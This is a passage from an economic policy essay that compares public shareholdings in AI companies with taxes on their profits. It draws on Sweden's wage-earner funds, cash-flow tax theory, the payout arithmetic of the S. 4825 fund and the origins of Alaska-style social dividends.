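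Warner's explanation fits the evidence better than one based on the employers or the party leaders alone. It explains why the leaders kept retreating and why they lost so little support among their own voters by doing so. It also fits the 1982 election, in which a clear majority opposed the funds but few people cared enough about them to change their vote.

Union control made the problem worse. Pensioners, students and the self-employed had no say, and union members, who made up about 85% of Swedish workers in the 1980s, had only an indirect one. Bildt's motion objected that the funds gave power to union organisations and their representatives, not to individual employees. A Liberal motion in the Swedish parliament argued that workers could eventually do what they liked with shares from their own company's profit-sharing scheme, but never with those in a wage-earner fund. The citizens' funds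 that Korpi proposed would have answered part of the objection about power, but they would not have reassured owners who feared losing control of their companies.

Few Swedes could have noticed any benefit. According to Bildt's motion, the funds paid for 0.38% of public pensions in their first five years. But opponents could point to specific costs. Local councils paid the extra contribution on their employees' wages, and Sundin calculated in *Slopande av löntagarfonderna* that the 130 million kronor a year from municipalities would have paid for 5,000 nursery places. Lindblad and Knutson wrote in the mid-1980s, in *Avveckling av löntagarfonderna*, that the funds had not created a single job in Värmland, where the Social Democrats had promised they would solve the county's problems.

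Cash payments might have helped protect the funds, but they could not have been large. At the end of 1991 the funds held about 3,100 kronor for each person aged 16 or over, so a 3% annual payout would have been 93 kronor, or about $15. The centre-right lost the 1985 election despite offering 700 kronor. Sweden is therefore a weak test of whether dividends can protect a fund. Alaska, which has paid much larger dividends, is a better test.

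Economic change mattered most towards the end. After the government deregulated finance in the mid-1980s, companies could raise money much more easily, which removed one of the Social Democrats' main arguments for the funds. Deregulation came too late to explain the concessions of 1978 and 1981, but it helps explain why the party had so little left to defend in 1991.

Rothstein considers the "political debacle" of the funds one reason Sweden has comparatively few employee-owned companies, despite its strong unions.

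### Why Sweden's pension funds survived

Bildt's government closed the wage-earner funds but left some public ownership of shares in place. It kept the Fourth Fund, one of the country's public pension funds (known as the AP funds), which had been buying shares since the 1970s. The wage-earner funds had belonged to the same pension system.

In 2000 the state reorganised the AP funds as part of a wider pension reform. The Social Democrats and four centre-right parties, including Bildt's, had agreed on the reform, according to the Swedish government's *AP-fonden i det reformerade pensionssystemet* (2000). The funds were to aim only for a good return and had no role in industrial policy.

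The AP funds still own and vote shares in Swedish companies. The Third Fund publishes an account of how it voted at company meetings (AP3, 2025). By 2020 the law limited a fund to 10% of the votes in a company, slightly more than the wage-earner funds' original 8%, according to the government's *Tillfällig ändring i Första–Fjärde AP-fondernas placeringsregler med anledning av covid-19*. So neither abstaining from votes nor a stricter voting limit can explain why the AP funds outlasted the wage-earner funds.

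Most people already accepted the purpose of the AP funds, since nearly everyone expected a public pension. Employers also had a formal role in choosing the boards. Under a regulation in Svensk författningssamling (2007), the official collection of Swedish laws, LO proposed four members for the boards of the First to Fourth Funds, two other union federations proposed four between them, and the main employers' organisation proposed four. On the wage-earner funds' boards, union representatives had outnumbered the other members seven to two.

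The cross-party agreement was probably the AP funds' most important protection. Any party that wanted to abolish them would have had to break a deal it had signed and explain how it would pay pensions instead. Svensk författningssamling's *Lag om ändring i lagen (2000:192) om allmänna pensionsfonder (AP-fonder)* (2025) still provides for four independent state funds, 25 years after the reform.

However, the agreement that protected the AP funds also moved 155 billion kronor from them to the state budget, almost eight times what the wage-earner funds had held at the end of 1991. The government considered the AP funds larger than the new pension system needed and wanted to compensate the budget for its part in the reform. *Omorganisation av Allmänna pensionsfonden*, a report by parliament's finance committee (Finansutskottet), supported the transfer. Even a fund that nearly every party supports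 can lose a large part of its assets if those parties agree on another use for them.

### Which lessons apply to AI companies

Warner (2026), in *Like a pancake on wet pavement*, finds the same imbalance between determined owners and indifferent beneficiaries in other Western European attempts to bring investment under public control between 1973 and 1983. It would probably recur with a share levy on AI companies. S. 4825 would cost existing shareholders trillions of dollars at once, giving them even more reason to fight than Swedish owners had, while each citizen would have much less at stake.

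To fight a levy, AI companies would need different allies from those Swedish business had. Thousands of small Swedish businesses paid the profits tax, and their owners were willing to march against the funds. A levy on large AI companies would not apply to small businesses, but it would reduce the value of many Americans' retirement savings, and opponents would surely say so. The Verasight poll found much more support for S. 4825 than Swedes expressed for wage-earner funds in 1981 or 1982. Part of the gap comes from the questions, since about a third of Swedes took neither side in September 1981 and Verasight offered no "don't know" option. Swedish support fell by almost half in eleven months, and there is no obvious reason to expect American support to be firmer.

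Weakening a plan to satisfy its opponents may not work in the United States either. The Social Democrats gave up compulsory share issues, limited the funds' votes and set an end date. Employers still organised their largest protest after most of these concessions. The weakened funds were too small to be useful to most people but still carried the name and reputation of Meidner's plan. An AI fund might avoid this if it were modest from the start and had support from both parties, as the AP funds did.

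The objection to union power applies mostly to Sweden, because no American union organisation has the position that LO had there, and none of the main proposals for AI companies would give unions control. Critics of S. 4825 worry instead about giving power to the federal government.

Meidner's original reason for the funds doesn't apply here either, because American AI companies don't owe their value to a national policy of equal pay. Supporters of a public stake in these companies also don't need to promise new capital for industry, as Feldt did, because private investors already supply so much of it. They would have to justify the stake mainly by the income it gave people, and Sweden's funds were too small to provide that income.

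## How a public stake compares with a tax on profits

A government that taxes profits already receives part of what every profitable company earns. The American federal rate is 21%, so the Treasury has a claim on AI companies' future profits without owning shares in them. An economist might therefore ask why the government should own shares when it could raise the tax instead. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) treats public ownership as one of its 34 options.

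A public stake and a tax on profits are easy to convert into each other. When the tax rate is 21%, a 5% stake gives the public 5% of the remaining 79% of profit, or about 4% of profit before tax. Raising the company's tax rate from 21% to 25% would bring in about the same amount. The 50% stake in S. 4825 corresponds to a tax rate of 60.5%.

### The state as a silent partner

Domar and Musgrave wrote in *Proportional Income Taxation and Risk-Taking* (1944) that by taxing an investor's income, the Treasury "appoints itself as his partner". If it also refunds losses at the same rate as it taxes gains, it shares the risk as well as the gains. In 1948 E. Cary Brown added that the government can contribute capital too, as Morrow explains in *Government as Investor* (2017). When a company can deduct the whole cost of an investment from its taxable profit at once, the tax it saves pays part of the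 cost.

Suppose a company spends 100 on a project that returns either 150 or 80 a year later, and the tax rate is 30%. Deducting the 100 cuts this year's tax bill by 30, so the company spends only 70 of its own money. Next year it pays 30% of whatever the project returns in tax. The state contributes 30 and gets back 45 or 24, as if it had bought 30% of the project in non-voting shares. The company and the state each gain 50% on their money or lose 20%.

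| | State pays in | State gets if the project returns 150 | State gets if it returns 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% tax, cost deducted at once | 30 | 45 | 24 |
| 30% non-voting stake, bought at cost | 30 | 45 | 24 |
| 30% tax on the profit, losses refunded | 0 | 15 | −6 |
| 30% tax on the profit, no refund | 0 | 15 | 0 |
| 30% stake taken free afterwards | 0 | 45 | 24 |

The company can undo the effect of the first tax by investing more. If it spends 143 instead of 100, the deduction saves it 43, so it has still put in 100 of its own money. Its 70% of the larger return comes to 150 or 80, the same as with no tax. This works only if it can find more projects that are equally good.

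Auerbach (2018), in *Tax Equivalences and their Implications*, gives the general rule. A tax of this kind, which economists call a cash-flow tax, multiplies every payment into or out of a project by (1 − t), where t is the tax rate. It therefore multiplies the project's net present value, its value today after subtracting the cost, by the same number:

value after tax = (1 − t) × value before tax

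A project that was just worth doing has a net value of zero both before and after the tax, so the tax does not discourage it. A project worth 10 more than it cost is worth 7 more to the investor after the tax. The state takes 30% of this extra return, which economists call a rent, and the investor still has a reason to go ahead.

The tax in the third row works slightly differently, because the company gets no deduction in advance. If the state instead borrows 30 at 4% interest to buy the stake, it owes 31.2 a year later, so it gains 13.8 or loses 7.2. The tax brings in 1.2 more in either case, which is 30% of the 4 that the company could have earned on safe bonds. Kaplow (1994), in *Taxation and Risk Taking*, shows more generally that a tax on investment returns amounts to a tax on the safe return plus a change in the government's own portfolio.

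A government in debt that taxes profits is already in much the same position as one that borrows to buy shares. If AI companies do badly, it loses revenue and still owes its debts. This weakens the objection that a public stake would expose taxpayers to a crash, though a stake would add to their existing risk.

The tax claim is also much larger than the stakes under discussion. OpenAI's March valuation of $852 billion reflects what investors expect to receive after the company pays its taxes. If OpenAI eventually paid the full 21%, the Treasury's tax claim would be worth about $226 billion, compared with $42.6 billion for a 5% stake. A safety rule that cut the company's profits by a tenth would cost the Treasury about $23 billion in future tax even without a stake, and the stake would add only $4.3 billion to that loss. Officials might still pay more attention to the stake, because the price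 of shares is public.

American law is fairly close to Brown's version. Businesses can deduct the cost of AI systems immediately, so a profitable company that buys $10 billion of chips saves $2.1 billion in tax that year. But if the company borrows the money, it can usually deduct the interest too. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, point out that the two deductions together can push the effective tax rate on an investment below zero. The Treasury then pays its own share of the cost and some of the company's. Morrow would deny the interest deduction to companies that deduct the whole cost at once.

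### A stake the state does not pay for

A donated or compulsory stake differs from a partnership because the state contributes nothing. In the last row of the table, the state takes 30% of the project after the company has spent its 100. The company keeps 105 or 56, a gain of 5% or a loss of 44%. If the two outcomes are equally likely, the company would not have started the project on those terms, but it can't get its 100 back by stopping now.

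A levy on past investment can raise money without discouraging that investment, because it has already been made, but someone who put money into an AI developer years ago may reasonably feel cheated.

Raising an ordinary tax can also give the state part of a project for free, so it differs from a share levy partly in degree. Suppose a company deducts an investment of 100 at a tax rate of 21%, and Congress raises the rate to 30% before the project pays off. The state contributed 21 through the deduction but collects 30% of the return, so it has taken nine percentage points of the project for free.

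### Losses without refunds

A tax on profits is equivalent to a public stake only if the government refunds the tax value of losses in full, which governments rarely do. If ten AI start-ups cost 100 each, nine fail completely and one returns 1,100, investors make 100 on the 1,000 they put in. With a 30% tax and full refunds, the state collects 300 from the winner and refunds 270 to the losers, keeping 30. Without refunds, it keeps the whole 300, and the investors' 10% gain before tax becomes a 20% loss after it.

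Suppose nine of ten start-ups fail and the tenth makes a profit of 1,000. Most of that profit only makes up for the losses on the other nine, even though it looks like a windfall. Korinek and Lockwood raise this problem about taxes on exceptional profits in general, since a high return may be a reward for risk. A state that bought 30% of each start-up would lose money on the nine failures, as the other investors would.

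The lack of refunds hurts large companies less. Alphabet can deduct a failed AI project from its advertising profits immediately, while a start-up with no other profits has to carry the loss forward to a profitable year, which may never come. Brown thought a long carry-forward would come very close to a refund, and he was probably right for companies that survive.

Carry-forwards also delay the public's income. Suppose a developer has lost $50 billion and then starts to earn $20 billion a year. US law lets it offset up to 80% of each year's profit with old losses, so for about three years it would pay $840 million a year in tax instead of $4.2 billion. That is fair to a company whose losses the state didn't share at the time, but a government that needed money for people who had just lost their jobs would have to wait for it.

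### Profits moved abroad

A company can also reduce its tax by reporting profits in another country, which was the weakness of Meidner's levy on multinationals. This is easier for AI developers because their most valuable assets are models, software and patents, which a foreign subsidiary can own on paper. Suppose an American company earns $10 billion and pays $6 billion of it to such a subsidiary to use a model. If the company pays a total of 14% tax on that $6 billion instead of 21%, it saves $420 million.

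A shareholder in the parent company doesn't have this problem, because a 5% owner of the parent also owns 5% of everything its subsidiaries earn, wherever they report it. If the American government held that stake, it would lose $420 million as a tax collector and gain $21 million as a shareholder. A fund that held shares only in a local subsidiary would lack this protection.

Tax reform could close much of the gap. David Gamage, a tax expert whose ideas Anthropic included in its 2025 list of possible measures, proposes treating a multinational and all its subsidiaries as one company and dividing its profit between places according to where its customers are. A country with 10% of an AI developer's sales could then tax 10% of the developer's worldwide profit. This would help countries that have no AI companies, but governments have struggled for years to agree on how to divide multinationals'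 profits.

### Gains that come before profits

AI developers became worth hundreds of billions of dollars while they were still losing money. A profits tax collects nothing from a company that is losing money, but a government that owns shares in it can sell them. According to Leddy, Sanders told the Senate that he wanted to tax the companies' stock, which he called "far more valuable" than their profits.

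A stake is worth more than its share of one year's profit because investors are paying for all future profits. A lasting tax at an equivalent rate would eventually collect about the same value. The advantage of shares is that the government can choose when to take the money. If it sells early and AI profits then fall well short of expectations, it keeps the proceeds, while a tax would have raised little. If profits exceed expectations, the tax would have raised more than the early sale.

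The government has to sell its shares to use this advantage. Cameron (2026) points out in *Silicon Valley Socialism* that the alternative is to force companies to pay larger dividends. Selling the shares would also mean losing their votes. A profits tax provides no votes, so it can't give the public a say in AI companies.

### Which is easier to undo

Congress cut the federal tax on corporate profits from 35% to 21% in 2017. In Brown's terms, it gave up 14 percentage points of the public's partnership in American business, without having to find a buyer or justify giving away public property, as a government would if it disposed of a 14% shareholding. Shares are probably harder to lose through an ordinary change of government, although Sweden closed its wage-earner funds, which were partly funded by a profits tax, within a few years of the 1991 election.

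A government can sell a large stake and spend the money in a single year. To spend the next thirty years of profits tax that quickly, it would have to borrow against the expected revenue.

### The promise not to do it again

A one-time levy on wealth, or capital levy, has long appealed to economists. The IMF's *Once And For All* (2013) compares it to finding that the government has taken $10 of the $40 you left on the kitchen table overnight. You can't avoid the tax, so it doesn't distort your choices. The government has also left a note promising not to do it again, but if you don't believe the promise, you will stop leaving money on the table. To avoid distorting choices, the levy has to be a surprise, and people have to be sure that it won't happen twice.

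Before companies invest, the government wants to promise low taxes. Once they have built their data centres, it has a reason to break the promise, and investors know this in advance. Economists call this a problem of time consistency.

If investors see a 10% chance each year of another 5% levy, they expect to lose roughly 0.5% of their investment a year, or a fourteenth of a 7% return. With the same chance of a 50% levy, the expected loss is about 5% a year, which is most of that return. Unlike a cash-flow tax, such a levy also discourages projects that were only just worth doing, because the state pays none of the cost.

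The historical evidence on one-off wealth levies is mixed. An influential 1989 survey by the economist Barry Eichengreen found few successes. One was Japan after the Second World War, where an occupying power imposed the levy and voters could not object. But Brassac (2026), in *Taxing Wealth & Enrichment*, notes that Eichengreen left out the European levies of the same period. West Germany's, adopted in 1952, created tax debts worth about 60% of a year's national income. O'Donovan (2021), in *One-off wealth taxes*, puts its rate at 50%, and owners paid in instalments over many years.

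France did less well with its levy of 1945. Taxpayers owed about 12% of a year's national income, but inflation of around 50% a year reduced the value of the instalments, and Brassac finds that the payments came to less than 4%. A levy paid in shares would avoid this, since shares are not a fixed sum of money. O'Donovan mentions transferring assets to a public fund as one way to pay. This would also spare owners from having to sell everything at once.

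O'Donovan argues that the credibility problem is smaller than the theory suggests. Taxpayers believed that the postwar levies were exceptional because the wars were exceptional. Voters also tend to resist new taxes, even on the rich. When Iceland and Ireland extended temporary wealth taxes after the financial crisis, the backlash was strong enough that both taxes soon expired. But some countries did repeat their levies, including Italy, Finland and the Netherlands, according to the Economics Observatory. Italy's 1937 levy paid for rearmament before the next war had begun.

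Investors would be harder to convince that a levy on AI companies was exceptional, because the reason for it would be the industry's high value, and investors fund new industries in the hope that they will become very valuable too. Under S. 4825, start-ups would know that they would face the levy later. Buying shares at the market price does not make investors fear further levies. A donation of shares causes less of this fear than a levy does, unless investors think the company gave the shares under pressure and will have to give more.

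Profits taxes have the same problem, though a milder one, because a government can raise the rate after companies have invested. A general tax increase affects thousands of companies that all have reason to resist it, while a levy on a few AI developers can take far more from each of them.

### Tax proposals for AI

Korinek and Lockwood start from the worry that automation will shrink what governments can raise from wages. In their model, the largest possible revenue from a wage tax, as a fraction of national output, is

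s / (1 + εs)

where s is the labour share and ε measures how strongly people cut their working hours when their take-home pay falls. If ε is 0.5 and the labour share drops from 60% to 20%, the maximum falls from 46% of output to 18%.

They would shift most of the burden to consumption. A lasting 25% tax on everything people buy is equivalent to a 20% tax on wages plus a one-time 20% levy on existing wealth, because it cuts what people can buy with either by a fifth. The rich would pay the tax whenever they spent their AI fortunes, no matter where the companies reported their profits. The poor would pay it too, but in the model the government returns the money in equal payments to everyone, so most of them come out ahead. The United States is the only one of the 38 countries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, without a national value-added tax, the usual way to tax consumption.

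A token tax would apply this idea to AI. Tokens are the small pieces of text that a language model produces, and developers often charge by the token. Korinek and Lockwood would tax only tokens sold to final consumers, because taxing business use would make production less efficient. In the call-centre example, the employer would owe nothing on the $1 million of AI services that replaced its workers. Such a narrow tax is therefore a poor way to recover what those workers lost, though under a general consumption tax the owners would still pay when they spent their gains.

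The same two economists oppose taxes on computing hardware or robots for now because they discourage investment. They would rely on such taxes only at a later, more speculative stage, when AI systems own most capital and reinvest most of what they earn. They compare taxing that capital to harvesting a forest, where taking more now leaves less to grow. In their simplest model, the best yearly tax rate on this capital is 1 − β, where β is how much people value consumption next year relative to this year. If β is 0.96, the rate is 4%. An owner running the systems for people's benefit should pay out the same 4%, so at that stage taxing the capital and owning it would have nearly the same result for the public.

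Economists disagree about whether governments should avoid taxing ordinary investment returns. Beare and Toda (2025), in *Optimal taxation and the Domar‐Musgrave effect*, model people whose investments carry individual risks, and find that taxing capital income is sometimes best because the state then shares those risks. This finding applies better to someone with all their money in one business than to the large funds that own much of the AI industry.

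The companies have published tax ideas too. Anthropic says that taxes on tokens or computing deserve serious study, even though they would reduce its own revenue. It also lists Gamage's proposal for a low yearly tax on the value of businesses, on top of the tax on their profits. This would be similar to Altman's 2021 levy, but paid in cash. At 1%, a developer worth $1 trillion would owe $10 billion a year even if it had never made a profit. But the same 1% would take a quarter of a safe 4% return, so the tax would discourage more investment than a cash-flow tax would.

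### When each does better

A profits tax works better than a public stake when nobody knows which companies will gain from AI. It covers AI developers, chipmakers and employers that replace their call-centre workers, as well as companies that don't exist yet. The government doesn't have to value any shares or decide when to sell them. To work as well as Brown's version, the tax would have to include profits reported abroad, give start-ups something close to a refund for their losses and stop companies from deducting both the full cost of equipment and the interest on loans used to buy it.

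Shares work better than a profits tax when a government can't tax the profits effectively. A small country can't do much to tax an American developer's worldwide profits, but it can buy the developer's shares. Shares also suit a government that expects later governments to cut business taxes, or one that receives the shares as a gift. Korinek and Lockwood see shares as insurance because they would pay most if AI made capital much more valuable. That argument supports a higher profits tax equally well, unless companies can shift their profits or get the tax repealed by lobbying.

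Compulsory share levies are harder to defend. Most of their advantages over a tax come from owning shares, which the government could instead buy with tax revenue without making investors fear another levy. Korinek and Lockwood prefer this approach for the same reason, but it is slow. A government that invested $50 billion a year at a 7% return would have about $690 billion after ten years, a tenth of what Sanders's office expects S. 4825 to raise at once.

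## How much a public stake would pay each person

If a government spent ten years building up a $690 billion fund and then paid out 5% of it a year, each American would get about $100. The same calculation works for any public stake:

yearly payment per person = stake × company value × payout rate ÷ population

The payout rate is the percentage of the fund's value that the government spends each year. S. 4825 sets it at 5%. The United States has about 342 million people.

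### From $13 to $12,000

Anthropic was worth $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading in November, so a 5% stake would have been worth $87.5 billion. An annual payout of 5% of that would be $4.375 billion, or $12.79 for each of 342 million people. Anthropic's shares have risen since then, but each additional $100 billion of company value would add only 73 cents to the payment.

Sanders's office expects S. 4825 to create a $7 trillion fund, which is 80 times as large. Five percent of that is $350 billion, or $1,023 per person. That is close to Alaska's 2026 dividend of $1,200 (Schena, 2026, *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers*).

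Sanders proposes paying each person $1,000 a year, although the headline of Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026) gives the figure as monthly. Paying everyone $12,000 a year would cost $4.1 trillion annually. A fund that paid out 5% of its value each year would need $82 trillion to cover that, about two-thirds more than the value of all the shares that the richest tenth of American households own.

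| Public stake | Value of the stake | Yearly payout at 5% | Per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of OpenAI, at its March valuation | $42.6 billion | $2.1 billion | $6 |
| 5% of Anthropic, at $1.75 trillion | $87.5 billion | $4.4 billion | $13 |
| 5% of five developers worth $3 trillion each | $750 billion | $37.5 billion | $110 |
| Fund claimed for S. 4825 | $7 trillion | $350 billion | $1,023 |
| Fund that pays everyone $12,000 | $82 trillion | $4.1 trillion | $12,000 |

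A call-centre worker who lost a $50,000 job would get about 2% of that salary from the $7 trillion fund. Children would receive the payment too, so a family of four would get about $4,100, which would help but wouldn't be enough to live on.

The payout rate matters as much as the size of the stake. At 3%, the rate Norway uses as a guide, the $7 trillion fund would pay $614 per person. A 5% payout keeps up with prices only if the fund earns 5% above inflation. A fund of shares can earn that much, but not reliably in every decade.

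### How Sanders's office got $7 trillion

The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders says only that the estimate uses "current valuations". It has not published a list of companies or a method, and the Associated Press story in Newsday attributes the estimate to Sanders.

If the fund owns half of the AI businesses, those businesses must be worth $14 trillion. Anthropic and OpenAI make up less than a fifth of that, even at Anthropic's November value. Most of the rest would have to come from companies like Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon, so the total depends heavily on how much of each company counts as an AI business.

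The estimate correctly ignores dilution, which lowers the price of each share but not the companies' total value. But that total probably wouldn't stay at $14 trillion. Reason objects that the bill would depress the valuations on which the estimate relies. Good reasons to expect this include the levy on later share issues, the forced split-ups, and the possibility that the government's representatives on the companies' boards might put other goals ahead of profit.

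Every 10% fall in the companies' total value would cut the fund by $700 billion and each person's yearly payment by $102. A 30% fall would leave $4.9 trillion and a payment of $716. Neither Sanders's office nor Reason estimates how far values would fall, and the office's calculation doesn't allow for any fall.

Sanders's answer to the risk of losses is that the public would get the shares for free. "We're not buying it. We're getting it," he told reporters (Munis, 2026, *‘Make AI work for ordinary people’*). The Treasury could not lose money it had never spent, but people who relied on $1,023 a year would lose half of it if the companies lost half their value.

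### What the bill promises

S. 4825 does not guarantee anyone a payment. In the U.S. Senate text, 5% of the fund's average value, minus running costs, is "authorized to be appropriated" each year. In American budgeting, an authorisation only permits spending, and Congress has to pass a further law to release the money.

Congress would also choose how to spend the money. The bill allows direct payments but also lists health care, education, housing and the environment. If Congress put half of the $350 billion into health care, the payment would fall to about $512 per person. The bill is still more specific than current practice. Schena notes that income from the government's existing shareholdings goes back to the government without a defined use, and he knows of no rule that would direct income from AI shares to people harmed by AI.

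The bill averages the fund's value at the end of each month over a single fiscal year, which would do little to steady the payments. If the fund fell from $7 trillion to $3.5 trillion halfway through the year, the average would be $5.25 trillion and the payment $768. If the fund then stayed at $3.5 trillion, the next year's payment would be $512.

For companies with no market price, the Treasury would use the latest price investors had paid, an appraisal or another reasonable method, and would have to update the value at least once a year. OpenAI is one of these companies, and a half stake at its March valuation would add $21 billion a year to the authorised payout, even if investors would no longer pay that much.

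### Where the cash would come from

A fund can spend dividends without selling shares, but fast-growing AI companies rarely pay them. Anthropic says in its filing to list on the stock market that it will not pay dividends soon, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's IPO filing confirms no dividends for investors* (2026).

Anthropic could not pay each person much from the cash it generates. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that in the first half of 2026 the company had $3.45 billion of free cash flow, which is the cash left after running costs and investment. That is a rate of about $6.9 billion a year. If Anthropic paid out all of it, a fund that owned half the company would get $3.45 billion a year, or $10 per person. Under S. 4825, the authorised payout on that half would be $43.75 billion, or $128 per person.

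The gap is even larger because private shareholders get the same dividend per share as the fund. To send the fund $43.75 billion, Anthropic would have to pay out $87.5 billion in total, almost 13 times its free cash flow and nearly twice its revenue, based on the second quarter. It had $122 billion in cash and short-term investments before its listing, but it had also signed contracts for $630 billion of computing, 70% of which it can't cancel. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts its computing commitments at roughly $800 billion.

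This could change quickly. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times that of a year earlier, and if its free cash flow doubled every year, it would pass $87.5 billion in the fourth year. But even mature companies don't usually pay 5% of their value in dividends. Large American companies as a group pay a little over 1%, which would come to roughly $200 per person on a $7 trillion fund.

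So the fund would have to sell shares, and it is unclear whether S. 4825 allows this. The bill says that no distribution "shall require the sale or other disposition of" the fund's shares. Axios reads this as a ban on selling and points out that the bill doesn't explain where the 5% would come from. But the wording only rules out forced sales, so the commission that runs the fund could perhaps still choose to sell. If it chose not to, Congress could authorise $350 billion a year from a fund that had only a fraction of that in cash.

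Bearer-Friend and Polcz expect the fund to sell shares regularly, and they argue that the stake is large enough for this not to dilute its influence. That can be true for a few years at most. A fund that started with half of a company and sold 5% of its shares each year would own

50% × 0.95^n

of the company after n years, or 30% after ten years and 23% after fifteen. The economists Saez and Zucman use the same arithmetic to show that a yearly 5% wealth tax would cut a billionaire's fortune in half after 15 years, compared with no tax. The fund's value in dollars would hold steady if the companies' values rose by 5.3% a year, but the public would own less and less of them. The sales would also be very large. Raising $350 billion a year would take about four times as much stock as Alphabet's enlarged share offerings of 2026.

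Avi-Yonah warns that these sales could eventually leave the public with no income. He suggests that the government could instead use a "golden share", a single share with special powers, to force companies to pay a dividend. The dividend would bring in cash for the government, but private owners would receive it too, and a developer that still needed to build data centres would have to borrow or raise money from investors to replace what it paid out.

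Bearer-Friend and Polcz also mention borrowing against the fund. If the government borrowed $350 billion a year at 4% interest, it would owe about $4.2 trillion after ten years. That might be tolerable if the fund had doubled to $14 trillion by then. If the fund were still worth $7 trillion, the debt would equal 60% of its value.

### The insurance argument

The best argument for a stake in AI companies is that it would pay most when people most need the money. Suppose a call-centre worker earns $50,000 and gets $1,000 from the fund. If AI proves very good at call-centre work, her wage might fall to $40,000 while AI companies triple in value, which would raise her payment to $3,000. If AI falls short of expectations, the companies might lose two-thirds of their value and her payment would drop to about $330, but she would keep her full wage. A savings account would pay her about the same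 in both cases.

This is insurance, though in the example it covers only a fifth of her lost pay. To cover much more, the companies would have to be worth far more. A half stake could pay everyone $12,000 only if they were worth $164 trillion, almost 12 times the value that Sanders's estimate implies. At 10% growth a year, reaching that value would take about 26 years, even if the fund never sold a share. By then, inflation of 2.5% a year would have cut the buying power of $12,000 nearly in half.

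The Treasury already has some of this insurance through taxes. In the scenarios in the Tax Policy Center's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here*, federal debt falls most when workers lose their jobs to AI and the savings go to owners of capital. But the United States taxes that income lightly. Taxing it at ordinary rates would bring the debt below its current share of national income.

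The insurance also works less well if the government buys the shares. Their price already reflects the large profits investors expect from AI companies, so the government would come out ahead only if profits exceeded those expectations.

### What the autumn of 2026 showed

Share prices also move for reasons unrelated to wages. Scripps News' *A wipeout for AI stocks sends Wall Street reeling* (2026) reports that shares tied to AI data centres fell so sharply on November 5, 2026, that they pulled down the whole market. *The economy is hot, but stocks are not* (Bomey, 2026) describes another fall on November 25, despite signs that the economy was doing well.

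On December 4 the technology-heavy Nasdaq index fell 2.36%, according to The Straits Times' *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries* (2026). Nvidia was delaying its quarterly accounts, and OpenAI was reportedly behind its revenue targets. The same morning, the government had reported that the economy unexpectedly lost jobs in November, so an AI fund would have lost value just as workers got bad news. A few bad days are a poor test of insurance meant to last decades, but households would feel these swings if their payments depended on the fund's value.

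The companies also fared differently. Nvidia fell by nearly 8% that day, while Anthropic rose more than 4% to a record, the Chinese newspaper National Business Daily reported. OpenAI's revenue was running at $50 billion a year at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier and almost 20% below its internal forecast. A government that had accepted 5% of OpenAI alone would have done much worse that autumn than one with 5% of Anthropic.

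Holding shares in several AI companies reduces this risk less than it might seem, because the companies invest in and buy from each other. The British magazine Prospect gives the example of Nvidia's $100 billion investment in OpenAI, which OpenAI committed to spend on Nvidia's chips. If OpenAI's growth stalls, Nvidia loses both a customer and part of its investment.

The AI companies that end up most successful may not exist yet. A fund that had taken 5% of every leading AI developer in 2020 would have missed Anthropic, which was founded in 2021. The levy in S. 4825 would address this better than a one-time gift because it also applies to new companies as they grow.

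### AI companies or the whole market

A fund that owned the whole market would be less exposed to these risks but would still depend heavily on AI. Chip companies alone made up 14% of the American market in late October, twice their share at the peak of the dot-com boom, according to 24/7 Wall St.

A $1 trillion fund that owns only AI companies would pay about $146 per person at first. So would a $1 trillion fund with 40% of its money in AI companies, roughly the same share as an S&P 500 fund, and the rest elsewhere.

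| What happens | Payment from the AI fund | Payment from the whole-market fund |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies triple in value, others lose 10% | $439 | $254 |
| AI companies lose half their value, others don't change | $73 | $117 |
| AI companies lose half their value, others gain 50% by using AI | $73 | $161 |

The AI fund is better insurance against the first future, in which today's AI companies keep most of the gains. In the third future, AI works but competition passes the gains on to the businesses that use it. Call-centre workers could lose their jobs in either future, and only the whole-market fund would pay them more in both. Nobody knows who will keep the gains, so the whole-market fund seems the better choice for a payment people are supposed to rely on.

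Bearer-Friend and Polcz calculate that a 2% levy on every company listed on American exchanges would create a fund of about a trillion dollars. On the same figures, a levy of about 14% could pay everyone $1,000 a year. The larger levy would take far less from each AI company than S. 4825 would, but it would also take shares from thousands of companies that have little to do with AI.

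## Alaska's fund and the politics of a yearly dividend

Alaska has paid nearly all its residents a dividend from a public fund every year since 1982. This is the longest-running social dividend, so it offers the best evidence on whether such payments discourage work and whether recipients protect the fund. The idea of a social dividend comes from economists who debated in the 1930s how a socialist economy could work.

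### Lange, Lerner and Meade

In 1936 the Polish economist Oskar Lange described an economy in which the state owned the factories but people still chose their own jobs and purchases. Each person would receive a wage and a social dividend from publicly owned capital and natural resources. Lange first wanted the dividend to be a fixed percentage of each worker's wage.

Lerner (1936), in *A Note on Socialist Economics*, showed why a dividend proportional to wages would put people in the wrong jobs. Suppose an easy job pays £2 a week and a hard one pays £3, and each worker adds as much to output as he is paid. A dividend of 100% of the wage raises these incomes to £4 and £6. Workers will move into the hard job until the last of them finds it £2 a week more unpleasant than the easy one, although he produces only £1 more there. If everyone gets the same dividend, the gap in pay stays at £1 and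 the problem disappears. Lange accepted the correction, according to Van Trier's *From James Meade's 'Social Dividend' to 'State Bonus'*.

James Meade had used the term a year before Lange, in a paper for the Labour Party that went unpublished until 1988. He wanted the dividend to reduce inequality, but he also wanted the government to raise it in a slump so that people would spend more. Van Trier points out that these aims conflict, because poor people need an income that doesn't fluctuate. A dividend from a fund of shares may serve neither aim well, since share prices tend to fall in a slump.

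To pay a dividend, the state needs property that is free of debt. Meade (1964), in *Efficiency, Equality and the Ownership of Property*, measured this as

net public ownership = (property the state manages − national debt) ÷ all property in the country

In Britain, the state ran £21 billion of the nation's £50 billion of property, or 42%, but it owed £28 billion, so its net share was −14%. Meade wanted to raise the net share gradually through budget surpluses, but not to 100%, because owning some property gives people security and independence.

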